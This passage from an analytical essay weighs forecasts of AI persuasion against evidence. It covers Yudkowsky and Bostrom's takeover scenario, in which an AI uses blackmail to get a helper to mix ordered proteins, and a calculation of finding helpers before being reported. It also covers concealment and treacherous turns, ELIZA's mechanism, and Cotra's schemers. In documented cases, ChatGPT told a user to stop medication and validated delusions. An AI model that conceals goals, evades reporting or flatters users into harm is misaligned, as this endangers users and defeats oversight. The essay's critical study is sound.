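The wider claim about persuasion appears in a chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008. He thought the word "intelligence" misled people by making them picture a machine that is brilliant at chess and mathematics but socially inept. He argued that charm, leadership and political skill are also products of thought ("Social skills reside in the brain, not the liver"), so a machine with superhuman general intelligence should also be superhumanly persuasive. He added that the range from the village idiot to Einstein, or to the statesman Otto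 von Bismarck, is a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human, so we can infer little about the upper limit from the best human persuaders.

This is a good argument that machines can learn social skill, but a weaker one that the skill has no ceiling close to the human level. A better chess player keeps finding ways to win, but no amount of intelligence will beat a competent opponent at noughts and crosses, because they can always force a draw. Persuading someone to act against their firm intentions could resemble either game, and which one may well vary from person to person. The comparison with amoebas can't settle this, because it concerns the persuader's ability, and the limit may depend on the listener.

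Bostrom and Yudkowsky repeat three comparisons from Yudkowsky's chapter for picturing a smarter mind. The mildest is with an exceptionally able human, and even a mind like that might lead political blocs. The other two are with a civilisation centuries ahead of ours and with a brain that differs in design from ours as ours differs from a dog's. Leading a political bloc takes much more persuasion than talking one's way out of the box, because it means winning the support of large numbers of people over years.

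Yudkowsky's most concrete scenario, which Bostrom retells in *Superintelligence*, requires the AI to get help from only one person. An AI with internet access works out how to design proteins that assemble themselves into tiny machines. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order and deliver them by courier. It then uses payment, blackmail or a cover story to get someone to mix the contents of the vials. The mixture forms a crude device that builds better ones, until the AI has machinery of its own.

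Unlike a gatekeeper, the helper guards nothing and hasn't resolved to refuse. The AI may use money and threats, which Yudkowsky's rules for the games excluded, and the helper doesn't have to know what the vials are for. Bostrom remarks that people all over the world use the skill this step requires every day, when they talk gullible internet users into following simple instructions. The superhuman part of the plan is the biochemistry. Yudkowsky adds that once the AI has its own machinery, it no longer needs blackmail or subtle economic pressure, so in this scenario it needs persuasion only until the vials are mixed.

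According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the major AI companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than humans at everything, and that life on Earth will end if they succeed. "Everything" includes persuasion. Their conclusion is firmer than Bostrom's. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, presents his thesis that catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion.

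### What the argument needs

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both describe an AI that uses arguments aimed at particular people, though they allow that it might also use bribes and tricks. Both assume that the AI is highly capable, has a stable goal, conceals that goal, and chooses people who have something it needs.

An AI with high capability in persuasion would succeed with people whom skilled human persuaders had failed to move. The argument doesn't require this, since the courier scenario needs only the talents of an ordinary swindler. It does require high capability of some kind, because those talents alone wouldn't be enough to take over the world. The Karlsruhe map shows this, since its premise about superpowers is only that the AI has the means to bring the world's resources, including humans, under its control. If AI persuasion turned out to be quite limited, Bostrom could keep his conclusion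 by relying on hacking or technology, but anyone who had predicted superhuman persuasion would have been wrong.

We could recognise a stable goal by comparing a machine's conversations. A machine with such a goal would use different arguments to push different people towards the same result, and after a refusal it would try again or turn to someone else. A chatbot that urges one user to leave a marriage and another to stay, depending on what each seems to want, doesn't show this pattern. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think self-modifying minds would tend to keep their goals, just as Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him want to kill. But a machine carrying out a week-long plan would need to keep its goal only until the plan was finished.

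Persuasion could also serve the goals of people rather than an AI. Bostrom imagines a country with a large technological lead using a superbly designed propaganda campaign for global unity to persuade its rivals' populations to disarm. The power would then go to the people who ran the campaign.

Concealment is harder to observe. One sign would be a machine behaving differently when it believes nobody is watching, and another would be deliberately failing tests of dangerous abilities. Bostrom also points out that when an AI first realises it should hide its thoughts, it hasn't yet hidden that one, so a permanent record of its internal activity might briefly expose it. A false statement alone isn't enough to show concealment, because a machine can be wrong without hiding anything.

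An AI could sometimes succeed without hiding its aims. The gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's games knew that the AI wanted to get out. Bostrom also describes a treacherous turn that involves no disguise at first. An AI whose final goal is to make its sponsor happy satisfies everyone with its useful answers and delightful personality. It has something to hide only once it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve that goal better.

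The last commitment combines careful choice of targets with concealment. An AI that chose its targets carefully would visibly approach people who have passwords, laboratory access or authority, and perhaps stop contacting them once they had helped. It could instead ask many people. If one person in 1,000 would agree to help a stranger with an odd errand, an AI that asked 3,000 people would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one helper. But asking more people makes concealment harder. Let *h* be the share of people who would help and *r* the share who would report the request to someone able to stop the machine. If the AI asks people one at a time, its chance of finding a helper before anyone reports it approaches *h*/(*h* + *r*) as it asks more people. When the two shares are equal, that chance never exceeds 50%. Choosing targets well helps because it raises *h* relative to *r*.

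For persuasion to bring an AI power, the people it persuades must also have something it needs. An AI might change the beliefs of a million people, but it is no closer to power if none of them gives it access, money, labour or political support.

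## Weizenbaum and the ELIZA effect

Bostrom's machine is dangerous to talk to only if it has great ability and a goal of its own. Joseph Weizenbaum began to worry because of a program that had neither. Weizenbaum, a German American computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA between 1964 and 1966, and IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* credits him with the first chatbot. People typed to ELIZA on a typewriter connected to a large shared computer, and the replies came back on the same typewriter.

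ELIZA was a general tool for running conversations. Its replies depended on a script, a separate list of keywords and rules. The script that made ELIZA famous, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encourages patients to keep talking by repeating their own statements back to them. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), who found the lost source code in MIT's archives and tell its history in the book *Inventing ELIZA* (2026), count at least five major versions of the program. They also found other scripts, including one for teaching mathematics. They object to the popular picture of ELIZA as a simple pattern-matching therapist. That picture is unfair to the system as a whole, although DOCTOR needed only a few simple rules to produce a reply.

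### How DOCTOR produced a reply

Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) includes the DOCTOR script, so a reader can work out the replies by hand. In the paper's sample conversation, a young woman types "My mother takes care of me." The program then goes through five steps:

1. It reads the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in its dictionary. It finds "my", "mother" and "me". The other words have no entry.
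2. In the same pass it reverses the pronouns, so the text becomes "your mother takes care of you".
3. It selects the keyword with the highest rank. Here that is "my", which has rank 2. "Me" has no rules beyond the swap, and "mother" has only a tag that marks it as a family word.
4. It tries the templates listed under "my". The first requires the word "your" with a family word somewhere after it. The sentence fits, and the program cuts off whatever follows the family word, which is "takes care of you".
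5. It takes the next reply on that template's list, "WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY", and attaches the piece it has cut off. The typewriter prints "WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY TAKES CARE OF YOU".

The template has four replies, which the program uses in rotation, and all four appear in order in the sample conversation. The woman's previous line also mentioned her mother, and the program gave the first reply, asking to hear more about her family. When she next types "My father", it gives the third, "YOUR FATHER". After a later sentence about him, it gives the fourth, asking what else comes to mind when she thinks of him.

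Ranking matters when a sentence contains several keywords. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains both "I" and "everybody". If "I" ranked higher, the program would only repeat the user's statement back to her. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who use the word usually have someone specific in mind, so the program asks who that is.

If the program finds no keyword, it can print a stock line such as "PLEASE GO ON" or a reply it stored earlier. Whenever "my" is the leading keyword, the program stores a second reply for later. Early in the sample conversation, the woman says that her boyfriend made her come here. Near the end she types only "Bullies", which isn't in the dictionary. The program then prints the oldest reply in its store, a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The stored reply looks like a therapist's insight.

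Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, points out that this last reply is the only one in the conversation that draws on anything before the woman's latest line, so any other continuity a reader notices is an illusion.

### What the user contributed

Weizenbaum had DOCTOR imitate a therapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world without looking stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", she will assume he has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. DOCTOR's users made the same assumption about the program, and Weizenbaum stressed that they had supplied the knowledge and insight they saw in it.

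An odd reply could even improve users' opinion of the program, because they would look for a cleverer interpretation. But Weizenbaum thought that if users had to invent too many excuses for the program, and the excuses started to contradict each other, they would give up and decide it wasn't so smart after all. A program with fewer obvious slips could therefore keep up the illusion for longer, even if it understood no more.

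DOCTOR repeated people's words back to them without necessarily agreeing. The script expresses sympathy when, for instance, a user is depressed, but it can also mildly challenge a user who complains about everybody by replying "SURELY NOT EVERYBODY". A sycophantic chatbot would be more likely to accept the complaint. Weizenbaum's program showed that people will confide in a machine that reflects what they say, but it didn't show how they would respond if the machine also told them they were right.

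### What Weizenbaum saw, and how good the record is

The best-known observation concerns Weizenbaum's secretary. In his 1967 account, she had watched him work on the program for a long time and one day asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked if he would mind leaving the room. Weizenbaum said that of course she knew she was talking to a machine.

He told the story again in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) and in later interviews. In a recording played on the radio programme 99% Invisible, he says that he asked her into his office, sat her down at the keyboard and looked over her shoulder. The accounts differ on whose idea the session was, but in all of them she typed only a few lines before asking him to leave.

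In *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, Berry and Ciston (2024) tried to identify her. They considered whether she might be a composite of several users, or even a running joke at MIT, but concluded that Weizenbaum's secretary did use ELIZA. In an update that August, they said they were highly confident of her name. Weizenbaum's account is still the only source for what she said to him.

Later writers often confuse her with the young woman in the sample conversation, whose identity is even less certain. Berry and Ciston found several versions of that conversation, some edited by hand, and think Weizenbaum probably assembled it from more than one session. In an archive copy from March 1965, the woman hopes to get along with her father, and her mother doesn't appear at all. The line about her mother traced above may therefore never have been part of that conversation. The printed script still produces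 the printed reply, so the account of the mechanism holds, but the published transcript is poor evidence of how a real user behaved.

The 1966 paper also reports that some people were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. Weizenbaum doesn't say how many there were, or what he had told them beforehand. In his 1976 book, which Berry and Ciston quote, he says he was startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR.

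Some psychiatrists were enthusiastic too. In a 1972 interview that Berry and Ciston cite, Weizenbaum called them "instant converts" who kept urging him to develop the program for clinical use. His friend Kenneth Colby supported the idea. Colby was a psychiatrist who had worked at an underfunded state hospital where patients saw a therapist perhaps once a month. Weizenbaum came to regard the proposal as wicked and attacked Colby for it at professional meetings.

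This is good evidence that some people reacted strongly to DOCTOR. We can't infer from it how common the reaction was, because Weizenbaum remembered and retold the cases that had surprised him and didn't count the people who tried the program once and were indifferent.

### Believing, confiding and acting

The name "ELIZA effect" came later and was in use on online forums by 1991. In 1995, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave a much-quoted definition. As Berry and Ciston quote him, people tend "to read far more understanding than is warranted" into words that computers string together. This definition is about belief, but in discussions of ELIZA people often conflate it with two other claims, that users confide in a program and that they act on what it tells them.

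The people who were hard to convince that ELIZA was a machine are evidence for the claim about belief. The secretary is evidence for the claim about confiding, but weaker evidence about belief than people usually suppose. Her boss was standing there reading what she typed, so she might have asked him to leave even if she thought of the program as a kind of diary, which people want to keep private without thinking that it understands them.

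People may even find it easier to confide when they are sure that nobody is there. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of artificial intelligence, says on 99% Invisible that people feel free to tell the truth to something they regard as "a nonjudgmental machine". If she is right, a person could confide in DOCTOR without believing that it understood them.

Weizenbaum had no evidence that anyone changed a decision because of something DOCTOR printed, and there was little in its output that could have changed one, because the script contains no advice. Nearly all its requests are for people to go on, say more or stop apologising. The ELIZA record contains nothing like the case of the Belgian man who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot also named Eliza.

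The psychiatrists who wanted to put the program in clinics were responding to how it seemed to treat patients, not following its instructions. Their reaction shows that people can give a machine an important job because it seems to understand, which was a large part of what Weizenbaum came to fear.

Weizenbaum was already worried in 1966 that people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output. He observed that whoever is responsible for such a decision must judge whether to believe the output. ELIZA showed how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding, and hence perhaps of judgement that deserves to be believed. "A certain danger lurks there," he wrote. The forecast was sensible, but his experience with DOCTOR shows only that people credited a program with understanding, not that they acted on its output.

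### Does it help to know how the program works?

In 1966 Weizenbaum expected that people would be less impressed by ELIZA once they understood how it worked. He opens his paper by saying that once someone explains a program's inner workings in plain language, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer thinks he could have written it himself. Weizenbaum said he wanted his paper to change readers' opinion of ELIZA in this way.

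The secretary is the usual counterexample, but the accounts show only that she knew she was talking to a program, not that she knew about the keywords, the ranks or the list of four replies. Someone can watch a colleague write code for months without learning how it works. Her case suggests that knowing they're talking to a machine doesn't stop people from confiding in it, but it is little evidence of whether understanding how the machine produces its replies would.

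In *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, a review of *Inventing ELIZA*, Gleick gives an anecdote about a better-informed user, the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins, who follows the philosophical literature on consciousness. In May 2026 Dawkins wrote about his long conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. He said that while talking to it "I totally forget that they are machines", and that he would keep any doubts about its consciousness to himself for fear of hurting its feelings.

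Gleick presents this as the ELIZA effect. It is a good example of how people can be polite regardless of what they know. But it is weaker evidence of a mistaken belief than the ELIZA cases, because reading the DOCTOR script's rules is enough to see that nothing in it could understand anyone, while nobody can settle whether Claude has experiences that way.

Only an experiment could separate the effect of knowledge from the other differences between a secretary and a biologist. Weizenbaum sketched part of one in 1966. He proposed telling people they were communicating with a machine, then finding out what the conversation led them to believe about it. He also suggested making the program worse in controlled steps to find the point where people stop believing in it. He reported no results from such an experiment in either of his two papers.

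To test whether an explanation protects users, a researcher would also need to explain the rules to some users, chosen at random, and not to others, and then measure belief and confiding separately. If McCorduck is right about why people open up to machines, a good explanation might reduce belief and increase confiding.

### Were the users deluded?

In his 1976 book, Weizenbaum concluded that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". This was arguably an exaggeration. A clinical delusion is a fixed belief, and asking to spend a few minutes alone with the program is not a symptom of one. He reports nobody whose false belief lasted for weeks or survived a patient explanation.

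Weizenbaum's own instructions also make it likely that many users were playing along, so a moving exchange with DOCTOR may have been acted. In the 1967 paper, he says that he told newcomers to role-play. They were to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and never step out of the role. If they did, the replies quickly got worse.

This explains a lot of what people typed, but not everything he reported. Someone who is only pretending that a machine is human should be easy to convince that it isn't. Strong emotional involvement would also be surprising in people who were just following instructions, although pretending can produce real emotion, as when actors cry real tears.

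Pretending and believing may also be less separate than the objection implies. Weizenbaum held that the illusion works because the user supplies the understanding the program lacks. Role-play is one way to get the user to start doing this, though Dawkins did it without being told to pretend.

Weizenbaum seems to have discovered something real but given it too strong a name. People who know that they are using a program can still respond to it as if it understood them. He could reasonably call that an illusion, and it is alarming even if it is not "delusional". That word also makes his prediction look closer to the recent crisis cases than it is. The false belief he had in mind was that the program understood its user, while in many of the crisis cases the false beliefs concern the user's own life or the wider world. His claim most closely matches what Torous calls the chatbot as the object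 of a delusion.

### The prediction in six parts

Weizenbaum didn't set out a forecast as neatly as Yudkowsky did. The table combines his warning of 1966 with his conclusion of 1976.

| Part | Weizenbaum's claim | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A few dozen keywords and some templates are enough | Simple programs leave people unmoved, and only advanced ones affect them |
| Person | Quite normal people, including some who know it's a program | Only people who are already ill, or who mistake it for a human, respond this way |
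| Means | Plausible replies, which the user fills with meaning | People respond only to real understanding or good arguments |
| Aim | None in the machine | The effect appears only when a machine is pursuing a goal |
| Act | People confide, and may then trust the machine's judgement | People confide but give its output no weight when they decide |
| Frequency | No rate, though he calls the illusion easy to create | Hardly anyone responds this way, even after long use |

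Today's chatbots can't confirm the capability entry, because they do far more than reverse pronouns. The evidence for it has to come from simple programs, and most of what Weizenbaum offered was a handful of stories about one of them. Newer systems are a much better test of the entries for person, aim and act. His fear would have been misplaced if ordinary people with no history of illness never came to rely on a chatbot's judgement, even after months of conversation with one that talks far better than DOCTOR.

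## Forecasts that systems trained to please would sway people without a plan

Weizenbaum wrote DOCTOR's replies by hand, and users' reactions didn't change them. Between 2019 and 2023, several researchers considered systems that developers adjust automatically based on users' reactions. They thought such systems could change what people believe or want, even if nobody had asked for this and the system had no plan to do it. Their forecasts are less famous than the box argument, but they describe systems much closer to today's chatbots.

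### From approval to influence

The authors differ on details but share most of an argument, which has three steps:

1. Developers can't easily measure whether a reply did the user any good, so they reward the system for something they can measure, such as ratings, clicks or long conversations.
2. Replies that please people score higher, and some of them also have an effect that nobody measures. They make the user surer of a belief, or more attached to the chatbot.
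3. Training makes high-scoring replies more common, so their side effects become more common too.

Training can strengthen the side effect without anyone choosing it, but only if replies that have it tend to get more approval. If replies that deepened a false belief scored no better than replies that corrected it, training would not favour them.

Training on human approval can turn people's slight preference for one kind of reply into a strong tendency in the model. In the textbook version of this training, the odds that the finished model gives reply B rather than reply A equal the original odds multiplied by e^(*d*/*β*). Here *d* is B's score minus A's, and *β* sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose people prefer a validating reply to a questioning one 55% of the time. The usual scoring method gives *d* = ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If *β* is 0.1 and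 the model used to give both replies equally often, it will give the validating one about 88% of the time after training. Real training mixes many signals and may stop well short of this, but the weak preferences that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured could still matter.

### Feeds that make people predictable

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the boldest claim, which was about social media algorithms rather than chatbots. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that an algorithm that chooses what people see in order to maximise clicks does best by changing its users so that their clicks become easier to predict. He thought that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so he expected such algorithms to push users towards extremes.

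In this version, changing the user is more than a side effect because it raises the algorithm's later scores. The algorithm learns to do this only if it counts clicks over a long period. Suppose item A has a 50% chance of a click and leaves the user's tastes as they were, while item B has a 40% chance but changes her tastes so that every later item has a 60% chance. An algorithm that counts only the next click will show her A. Over ten items, though, showing her items like A brings 5 clicks on average, while starting with B brings 0.4 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.8.

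Russell presented this as already happening, and listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he still stated flatly that the algorithms "learn to manipulate humans", but he was more careful about the consequences, saying only that this "may" be contributing to polarisation.

In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), Zach Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change users' preferences. He doubted that existing systems did, because changing people is hard and an algorithm can gain much more by finding out what they already like. He also pointed out that introducing someone to a new video channel may make their clicks more predictable without changing what they want.

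The evidence for Russell's claim was thin. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, reported that a team including Russell found that some recommender systems try to manipulate users' preferences and moods. But Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, describe the work as a simulation and think it's unclear whether real systems do this. A simulation can show that an algorithm would gain by changing people who behave like the simulated users, but real users may be harder to change.

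According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Russell regards this as an unintended by-product of how designers build the algorithms. Russell (2022) adds in *If We Succeed* that a machine needn't form its own objectives to cause a catastrophe. It is enough for people to give a highly competent machine an objective that leaves out something they care about. The algorithm he describes has a goal, as Bostrom's superintelligence does, but its makers chose that goal, which is only to collect clicks.

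### Propaganda tools and lonely users

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, was more worried about people who would use AI to change other people's minds. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), he listed six kinds of tool, including a "coach" that follows a conversation and suggests what to say next. Another was a chatbot with millions of daily users, which its makers would first optimise for engagement and might later retrain to promote a government or an ideology. In most of his examples someone chooses the message, so only the chatbot's first stage, when it is optimised for engagement, closely fits the argument that systems trained for approval would sway people without a plan.

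He expected progress to be "gradual and slow" and thought people would get somewhat worse at collectively working out what is true, but he doubted that AI propaganda would drive the world insane. He gave only a 5% chance that persuasion tools would be a more important problem than AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals we intend.

In August 2021 he published *What 2026 looks like*, a story of the next five years. He wrote each year as his best guess at what would follow from the year before, and fully expected reality to diverge from it. Several passages concern chatbots that please people:

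- In 2024, developers who have rewarded a chatbot for long conversations find it blatantly stalling to prolong them, and they quickly fix the problem.
- In the same year, a stereotype develops of the naive loner whose only friend is a chatbot and who thinks it is conscious. Kokotajlo adds that the stereotype has some basis in reality.
- By 2026, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly, and many treat them as friends. Users constantly ask the chatbots about their feelings, and the chatbots learn to answer "in whatever way gets positively reinforced".

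The last item is a very pure form of the argument from approval. In the story, chatbots talk about pain and injustice because users are bored by a machine that denies having feelings. No company decides that its chatbot should do this, and some try to prevent it.

Kokotajlo gave much more space to politics. He predicted that by 2026 AI propaganda would be powerful enough to divide the internet into four territories, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. This mostly didn't happen. Even *Introducing AI 2027*, which is full of praise for his 2021 story, lists the expected rise in AI propaganda among the story's errors.

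Collier (2026) went through the story with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Kokotajlo agreed that he had basically been wrong about propaganda, although he thought the true amount of it was very uncertain because the people who run bots don't publish their results. He said that if a company wanted to influence people subtly, we should expect something like ChatGPT's sycophancy, which makes users more addicted without any one sentence being responsible. He also declined credit for predicting a feedback loop in which users posted chatbots' unusual statements about themselves online and the posts then entered the training data for later models.

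### What approval could teach a model

A month after Kokotajlo's story, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra explained why approval is a poor guide to what a model has learned. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra (2021) imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child can judge applicants only by how they behave in tests the child designs, and three kinds of applicant could pass: "saints", who want to help; "sycophants", who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term; and "schemers", who want the company for themselves and will behave well until they have it.

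The child stands for the people who train a powerful model, since they can see what it does but understand little of how it works inside. Cotra thought it likely that they would sometimes approve of bad behaviour because it looked good. She suggested that a model advising investors might put them into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent, and that one writing news might fabricate exciting stories to win readers. If the trainers noticed and penalised such behaviour, the model might become honest, or it might learn to hide what it was doing.

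Cotra's sycophant is more alarming than a chatbot that flatters people. It pursues approval single-mindedly, and would even tamper with cameras to make bad outcomes look good. A chatbot can agree too readily out of something more like habit, without pursuing any goal. The flattery in the crisis cases therefore is not enough to show that anyone has built a sycophant in her sense.

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* repeats Cotra's analogy but focuses on the schemers, because its subject is models that only pretend to share their makers' goals.

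In *Risks from AI persuasion* (December 2021), AI researcher Beth Barnes came closest to describing how ordinary chatbots would influence people. Barnes defined three levels of success at persuasion. For each, Barnes estimated how likely it was to become feasible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods.

| System | What it would have to achieve | Probability |
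|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | A person who has been told that the AI may be lying talks to it for as long as they like. There is an even chance that they then trust it above other sources for the next few days. | 15% |
| Companion | After some months, there is an even chance that the user has an emotional bond with it. It then affects their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. | 30% |
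| Assistant | It is right about everyday matters that the user can check. There is an even chance that the user then prefers its advice to their friends' on matters they can't check. | 30% |

In the first row, the person is warned in advance, as in the AI-box experiment. Barnes thought this case was the least likely, and she called all three figures "very made-up numbers".

She doubted that short conversations could change people much. Political canvassing seems to have little effect, and only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning between 2011 and 2017. Friends and partners probably have far more influence, but a campaign can't give every voter that much attention, while a chatbot can. On this view, a chatbot's influence would depend more on spending many hours with someone than on making a brilliant argument.

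Barnes also explained why training would tend to favour persuasion over truth. A developer can train a persuasive system by paying people to talk to it and asking them what they think afterwards. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys 30 million ten-minute conversations. Training a system to explain things correctly requires experts to check its explanations, which is much harder to do on that scale. Even developers with no wish to persuade anyone might therefore train on "naive customer feedback", which Barnes advised against, and get a system that tells people what they want to hear. The thumbs-up signal in OpenAI's April 2025 update was roughly this kind of feedback.

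Her scenarios were less definite than this argument. In her central scenario, assistants learn within five years to argue well for whatever the user already believes and weakly for the other side. After ten years, 1% of people have given money to a small AI-promoted cult or regularly chat with its AI. In a pessimistic scenario, people use chatbots to make themselves more extreme in their existing religion or politics. She thought the threat was perhaps a tenth as large as that of AI systems seeking power for themselves.

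### Persuasion without intent

By March 2023, when Matthew Burtell and Thomas Woodside of Yale published their paper, they had real examples to discuss. They define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and deliberately leave intent out of the definition. Their clearest case is Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google asked in 2022 to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. While talking to LaMDA, he became convinced that it was sentient, and he went public after Google put him on leave. Google had not designed LaMDA to convince anyone of this.

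Microsoft launched Xiaoice, a companion chatbot, in China in 2014. Its designers explicitly optimised it to keep conversations going. According to an in-house study, a session with Xiaoice averaged 23 turns, compared with nine in text conversations between people. By 2020, 660 million people had used it.

These things had already happened, so the authors deserve credit only for noticing them. They predicted that AI persuasion would probably increase as more chatbots came to resemble people, and they presented more specific dangers as possibilities. A virtual girlfriend might recommend a restaurant that had paid for the mention, or ask what her user thought of a televised debate and then cast doubt on one of the candidates. If machines ended up with most persuasive power, people might lose some control over their own future.

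The paper gives arguments on both sides. A chatbot never gets tired and can choose the most persuasive of many draft replies, but it has no face or body language to inspire trust, and people often distrust new technology. The paper leaves open whether people would conform to a machine's opinions in private as they do to a group's.

### Why they expected politics and advertising

None of these authors treated private delusion or suicide as the main danger. Russell and Kokotajlo worried most about politics, while Cotra's examples came from finance, biotechnology and journalism. Barnes, Burtell and Woodside wrote mainly about advertisers, governments and ideologies.

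One likely reason is that campaigns and advertisers will pay for persuasion, so they come to mind first as users of persuasive AI. Hardly anyone would pay to convince a stranger that his neighbours are spying on him, but a chatbot that earns approval by agreeing with him may still convince him of it.

Barnes noted that brain damage and drugs can leave people certain that impostors have replaced their families, which shows that someone can firmly believe a thing against all the evidence. But she thought it would be much harder to make people that certain of a belief the persuader had chosen. She was probably right, but this difficulty matters less than it seems to, because a chatbot that validates its users doesn't have to choose what they believe.

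### Could anything have proved them wrong?

A sceptic could say that "optimisation for approval" would fit anything a chatbot did. It can explain both flattery and correction by assuming that people like whichever one they get. The person whose approval counts can also change, from the user to a paid rater or the company's lawyers.

The objection is fair to the slogan, but the authors also said things that events or experiments could contradict.

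| Author | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | Feeds that maximise clicks make users more predictable | Users of such feeds become no more predictable than users of other feeds |
| Kokotajlo | Propaganda splits the internet into separate territories by 2026 | People with opposing politics still share the main platforms |
| Cotra | People who rate a model's behaviour sometimes reward bad behaviour that looks good | Raters reliably see through it |
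| Barnes | On contentious topics, users reward one-sided support for their own views | Users rate balanced answers just as highly |
| Burtell and Woodside | More humanlike chatbots will increase AI persuasion | They influence people no more than older, cruder systems did |

Kokotajlo's claim failed, so it was possible for these forecasters to be wrong. Cotra's essay is the most vulnerable to the sceptic's complaint that such forecasts can't be proved wrong. She writes that training on approval might produce a saint, a sycophant or a schemer, and hardly any behaviour would rule out all three. Her claim about raters is testable but modest.

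Barnes made the riskiest forecast, because she specified where training on approval would work well and where it would fail. She expected assistants to be accurate about things people can check, and to tell people what they want to hear about things they can't. This distinction also explains a result that seems to count against the whole argument. Burtell and Woodside report that GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from about 29% to 59% after training on human feedback. Raters can look up whether a cold day disproves global warming, but not whether a user's sister secretly hates her. Barnes would have been wrong if chatbots trained on approval had questioned beliefs that raters can't check as readily as they correct those that raters can.

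## What people did after long conversations with chatbots

Weizenbaum never reported that anyone had acted on what DOCTOR printed. Since 2023, users, families and lawyers have described many people who acted after talking to a chatbot. Some stopped taking medicine or wrote to security agencies about a discovery that was not real. One man set out to meet a character who did not exist, another killed his mother, and several people took their own lives. To compare these cases with the old predictions, we need to know whether the person or the chatbot first suggested the act, and how good the evidence for that is.

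### Four grades of evidence

The best evidence available is a complete chat log that a reporter or researcher with no stake in the case has read. Excerpts are weaker because a family, a lawyer or the user chose them. They are usually genuine, but a reader can't see what led up to them or what the chatbot wrote on other days. Testimony from relatives or lawyers about a conversation's contents is weaker still.

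A court finding would be stronger evidence than any of these, because both sides could test the whole log in front of a judge or jury. None of the cases below appears to have produced one. Several judges have allowed suits to go ahead, but at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's story is true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy.

### Stopping medication

Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025 he asked it about the idea that we live in a simulation. In June, The New York Times reported that he had spent the following week convinced he was trapped in a false universe. He asked ChatGPT how to get out and told it which drugs he was taking. ChatGPT told him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and to have as little contact with people as possible. He did both. When he later challenged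 ChatGPT, it replied that it had lied to him, and it encouraged him to alert OpenAI and the press.

Torres gave the newspaper his transcript for that week, more than 2,000 pages, so the evidence is of the best grade. He told ChatGPT that he wanted to escape and which drugs he was taking, but ChatGPT was the first to suggest that he stop taking them. OpenAI told the newspaper it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might unintentionally reinforce or amplify harmful behaviour.

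In a more recent medication case, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in 2026, the year she died, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive. People usually have to ask for a schedule like that, so she may have been the first to suggest stopping the drug, but this isn't clear from the allegation.

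### Warning the authorities

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, had used ChatGPT for about two years, mostly for emails and recipes. In May 2025 he asked it to explain the number pi in simple terms. Over the next three weeks he spent more than 300 hours talking to it, an average of about 14 hours a day, and came to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), which his lawyers filed against OpenAI, quotes dated messages that show how the belief grew:

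1. Brooks remarked that current mathematics seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world", and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful".
2. ChatGPT gave his theory a name and suggested that it might reframe some of the deepest mysteries in mathematics.
3. It told him that the theory could break the encryption that protects global payments. When he asked whether it was stuck in some role-play, it assured him that it wasn't.
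4. On 19 May he wrote that his brother thought he was having some sort of mania. ChatGPT replied that his brother hadn't seen the whole process, and that Brooks was neither manic nor delusional.

He then wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other bodies to warn them. ChatGPT helped draft the emails and recommended that he call himself an "independent security researcher" on LinkedIn. When nobody answered, it told him that at least one security agency was probably watching him and he had a moral obligation to escalate.

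Brooks says ChatGPT urged him to give the warnings. The message about escalating only partly supports this claim, because he had already begun writing to people by then. But he didn't come to ChatGPT with a plan to contact anyone. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, by his lawyers' count, and each time it reassured him.

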